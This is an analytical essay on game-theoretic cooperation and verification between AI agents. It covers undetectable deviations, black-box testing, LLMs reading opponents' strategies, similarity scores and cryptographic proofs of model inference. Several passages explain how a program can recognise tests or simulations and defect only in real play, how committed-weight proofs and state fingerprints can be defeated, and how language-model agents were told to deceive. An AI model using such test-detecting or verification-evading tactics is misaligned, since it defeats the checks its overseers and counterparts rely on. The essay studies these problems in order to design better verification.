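Sometimes an agent can change what its program does without changing anything the other side sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action the player might want, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. They proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the programs can sustain only outcomes that are already Nash equilibria of the game without programs. The theorem covers pure equilibria, in which neither player chooses its program at random.

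When two programs are in equilibrium, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. The first player could replace its program with one that looks the same but takes the best action against whatever the second program is doing. The second program would receive the same belief as before, so it would act as before. But in equilibrium no replacement can improve a player's payoff, so the first player's original action must already have been a best reply. The same argument applies to the second player. Every ordinary Nash equilibrium also remains possible, because the players can submit programs that ignore their input and always take the equilibrium actions.

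In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. A program may contain a very harsh response, but it cannot make it depend on what the other side really does. A bad signal is then equally likely after fair and unfair conduct, so the likelihood ratio in the deterrence inequality is 1 and no punishment is severe enough to deter unfair conduct.

Cooperation in this game fails if even one player can deviate undetected. That player defects in any pure equilibrium, so the other does better by always defecting than by cooperating. The ability to hide its conduct therefore leaves a player worse off, and the player has a reason to give it up if it can show that it has done so. The theorem covers a single game in which the programs receive only these beliefs as input. In repeated play, each side also learns from the other's past moves.

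Black-box testing means giving a program inputs and watching what it does. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player can change its program's behaviour on any input outside the test set without changing any test result. Tests deter unfair conduct only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test, and running more tests makes no difference if it recognises every one.

Oesterheld's simulation-based program, which has a small probability ε of cooperating without checking, has the same weakness. Suppose the other program detects a share r of simulations and cooperates in all of those. Occasional defection in the real game then raises its payoff if 3(1 − ε)(1 − r) is less than 2. If ε is 10%, r must be above 26%. A program that detects every simulation can defect in every real game and get 5.

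### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues relied on simulations to study cases between full information and none. The simulations used eight programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 when it reveals nothing to 1 when it identifies the program exactly. In one version, programs that behaved alike gave similar signals, while in the other, programs with similar code did.

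For each level of caution, full cooperation was possible only at or above a threshold level of transparency. With signals based on behaviour, the threshold was 0.14 at a caution of 0.5 and 0.48 at a caution of 0.8. With signals based on code, it was 0.07 at a caution of 0.5. Programs with a caution of 1 needed full transparency with either kind of signal.

The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. None below it did, and most of those ended in mutual defection. These figures assume that the short proofs in the open cases do not exist. If they do, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

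A more cautious program is harsher because it defects against more of the opponents it is unsure about. With the payoffs in these simulations, the break-even share of conditional cooperators in the simple case is again one third, so a program that demands 80% or 100% certainty defects against many opponents with whom it would gain on average by cooperating. The numbers depend on the choice of eight programs and should not be applied to real agents. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency helps in every game, because extra information changes how programs behave as well as what they can detect.

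Punishers are still necessary even with full transparency. In every fully cooperative equilibrium found with these eight programs, both players used FairBot at least one ninth of the time.

### Programs and language models as readers

In an early test of reading code, 21 programs played a prisoner's dilemma in which each received its opponent's source code. Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reports that the top three ignored the code and moved at random. Their ranking was partly due to luck. When a commenter reran the tournament 100 times, the winner fell to third place, and a program that had defected against everything except the unconditional cooperators took first. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so any opponent that simulated it twice would run out of time. Several participants thought the serious entrants had prepared for sophisticated opponents but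 met mostly simple ones.

Language models make reading code much easier. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

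If conditional cooperators could predict their opponents' moves with 88% accuracy, cooperating would be worthwhile when at least 46% of possible opponents were conditional cooperators. Newer models can probably read code better than o4-mini can. But these strategies were not written to mislead readers, and an agent that wants to exploit others would try to mislead them.

In a second experiment, agents running the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs for ten successive ten-round games. Each program could read its opponent's code during play, and the agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing their next one. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. Agents told to deceive wrote programs with feints but did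 not earn substantially more than their opponents.

Even with perfect access to code, these agents came to rely mainly on rewarding and punishing each other's behavior. This is weaker evidence against verification than it seems, because an agent that had already studied its opponent's last program had less need to read the next one during play.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, used nine short prose texts as strategies instead of code. In each round, one player either splits a sum of 60 evenly or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and decided what the dividing player's text required. Glass assumes that money has diminishing value, so the recipient gains about five times as much from sharing as the giver loses. If money had constant value, sharing would create no surplus.

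The three best strategies all set conditions:

- **Mirror** shares with anyone who would share with it.
- **Cooperation coalition** shares with cooperators, but takes from those that also share with exploiters.
- **Chivalry** treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional cooperator.

Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Two other language models agreed with 96% and 97.5% of the 81 decisions. They disagreed only on borderline cases, such as whether a strategy counted as helping exploiters. A reader of prose does not need a proof, but it can misread. Glass calculates that being wrongly classed as unfair hurts a strategy about five times as much as one needless act of sharing.

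Some players still punished each other even though they could read each other's strategies accurately. The strategy Cooperation coalition takes from unconditional cooperators because they subsidise exploiters. Chivalry defends unconditional cooperators, so the two strategies take from each other even though both support cooperation. Glass suggests that if players could share any proportion of the sum, milder punishments could cut the waste from such disputes by more than a factor of ten. The game also leaves out the main difficulty with verification, which is that an agent might publish one strategy and follow another. Players can't do this in the game because the judge carries out each text exactly.

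### Cooperating on the basis of similarity

Agents may not need to read each other's policies. In a model by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, each agent sees only a score for how much the two agents' policies differ. Suppose cooperating gives the other agent 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1. Each agent submits a threshold and cooperates if the score is at or below it. The score is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

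If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2 points on average. But the gap of 0.1 makes the other player defect 10% of the time, so the first player loses 0.3 points. So neither player gains by becoming slightly less cooperative. A wider range of errors makes no difference if both players raise their thresholds to match. This result depends on every move towards defection raising the score, which an undetectable deviation would not do.

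A suitable score can provably support every outcome that gives each player more than the other could force it down to. Under some further conditions on the game and the score, the best equilibrium in a symmetric game gives both players the same payoff, which leaves less room to disagree about what is fair.

They also trained neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs without prior practice, the networks generally ended up defecting. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks, and 26 of these runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The researchers warn that practice against random opponents may not teach a network to recognise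 skilled ones. Someone also has to supply a score that both sides can trust.

### Proving which program is running

An agent can show one program and run another, but cryptography can partly prevent this. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a scheme in which a provider publishes a hash of its model's weights, a short string that identifies them without revealing them. The provider then sends each answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from those weights and reveals nothing else about them.

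*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that such a proof certifies only that some set of weights matches the published commitment and produces this answer in the declared architecture. Those weights can be computationally trivial, so the proof does not show that the provider is running a capable or fair model unless someone trustworthy has examined the committed weights.

Such proofs are also slow, taking hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a fragment of text) for models the size of LLaMA-2, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). None of the four vendors covered in *Beyond Training* (2026) offers them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. This cuts the time from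 minutes to milliseconds, but relies on the assumption that models that behave differently leave different records.

Other methods don't need such proofs. A provider can publish fingerprints of the model's internal states, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the provider could write any text first and then compute matching fingerprints. A verifier with a trusted copy of the model can instead compare its outputs with the provider's. One such test almost perfectly detects a compressed version of a model within 300 tokens.

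| Method | What it certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The answer came from the committed weights | What kind of model those weights form |
| Sampled record of the computation | The answer very probably came from the committed model | Whether a different model could leave a similar record |
| Fingerprints of internal states | The model's states can be matched to the text | Whether the model wrote the text |
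| Comparison with a trusted copy | The outputs match those of a known model | How that model will act in new situations |

Proof that an agent is running a particular program is most useful when the program is simple enough to read, since the reader then knows that conclusions drawn from the code apply to that agent. With a neural network, the proof shows only that the model playing is the one someone tested. A model that recognises tests can pass them and still act unfairly later with the same weights. The other side could also run the tested model and ignore its answer, unless the proof also shows that the action came from the model.

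### What would settle the question

An experiment could measure how reliable verification is when someone is trying to defeat it. Some participants would write fair programs, and others would earn money for programs that look fair but defect. Readers would then classify each program as fair or unfair. If they flagged 99% of the unfair programs and 1% of the fair ones, deterring a gain of 1 would require a severity of 1.02, and a fair agent would lose about 0.01 on average, far less than with any signal in the opening example. The deceivers should be able to revise their programs after learning which ones the readers caught, because readers who are accurate on a fixed set of programs may become less accurate once the deceivers adapt.

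For neural networks, researchers could train pairs of models that behave identically in tests, but one of which defects in real play. Evaluators would try to tell them apart using test results alone, then with proof of identity, and finally with the weights and tools for interpreting them. Duclaux and colleagues expect such tools to help. If evaluators did no better than chance even with the weights, undetectable deviations would be a practical problem, and agents would have to rely on punishing conduct over repeated play. If evaluators could identify the defectors from the weights, agents could refuse in advance to deal with them.

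Both experiments should count punishments between agents that read each other correctly but disagree about what is fair, as Chivalry and Cooperation coalition do. Better verification would not prevent these punishments.
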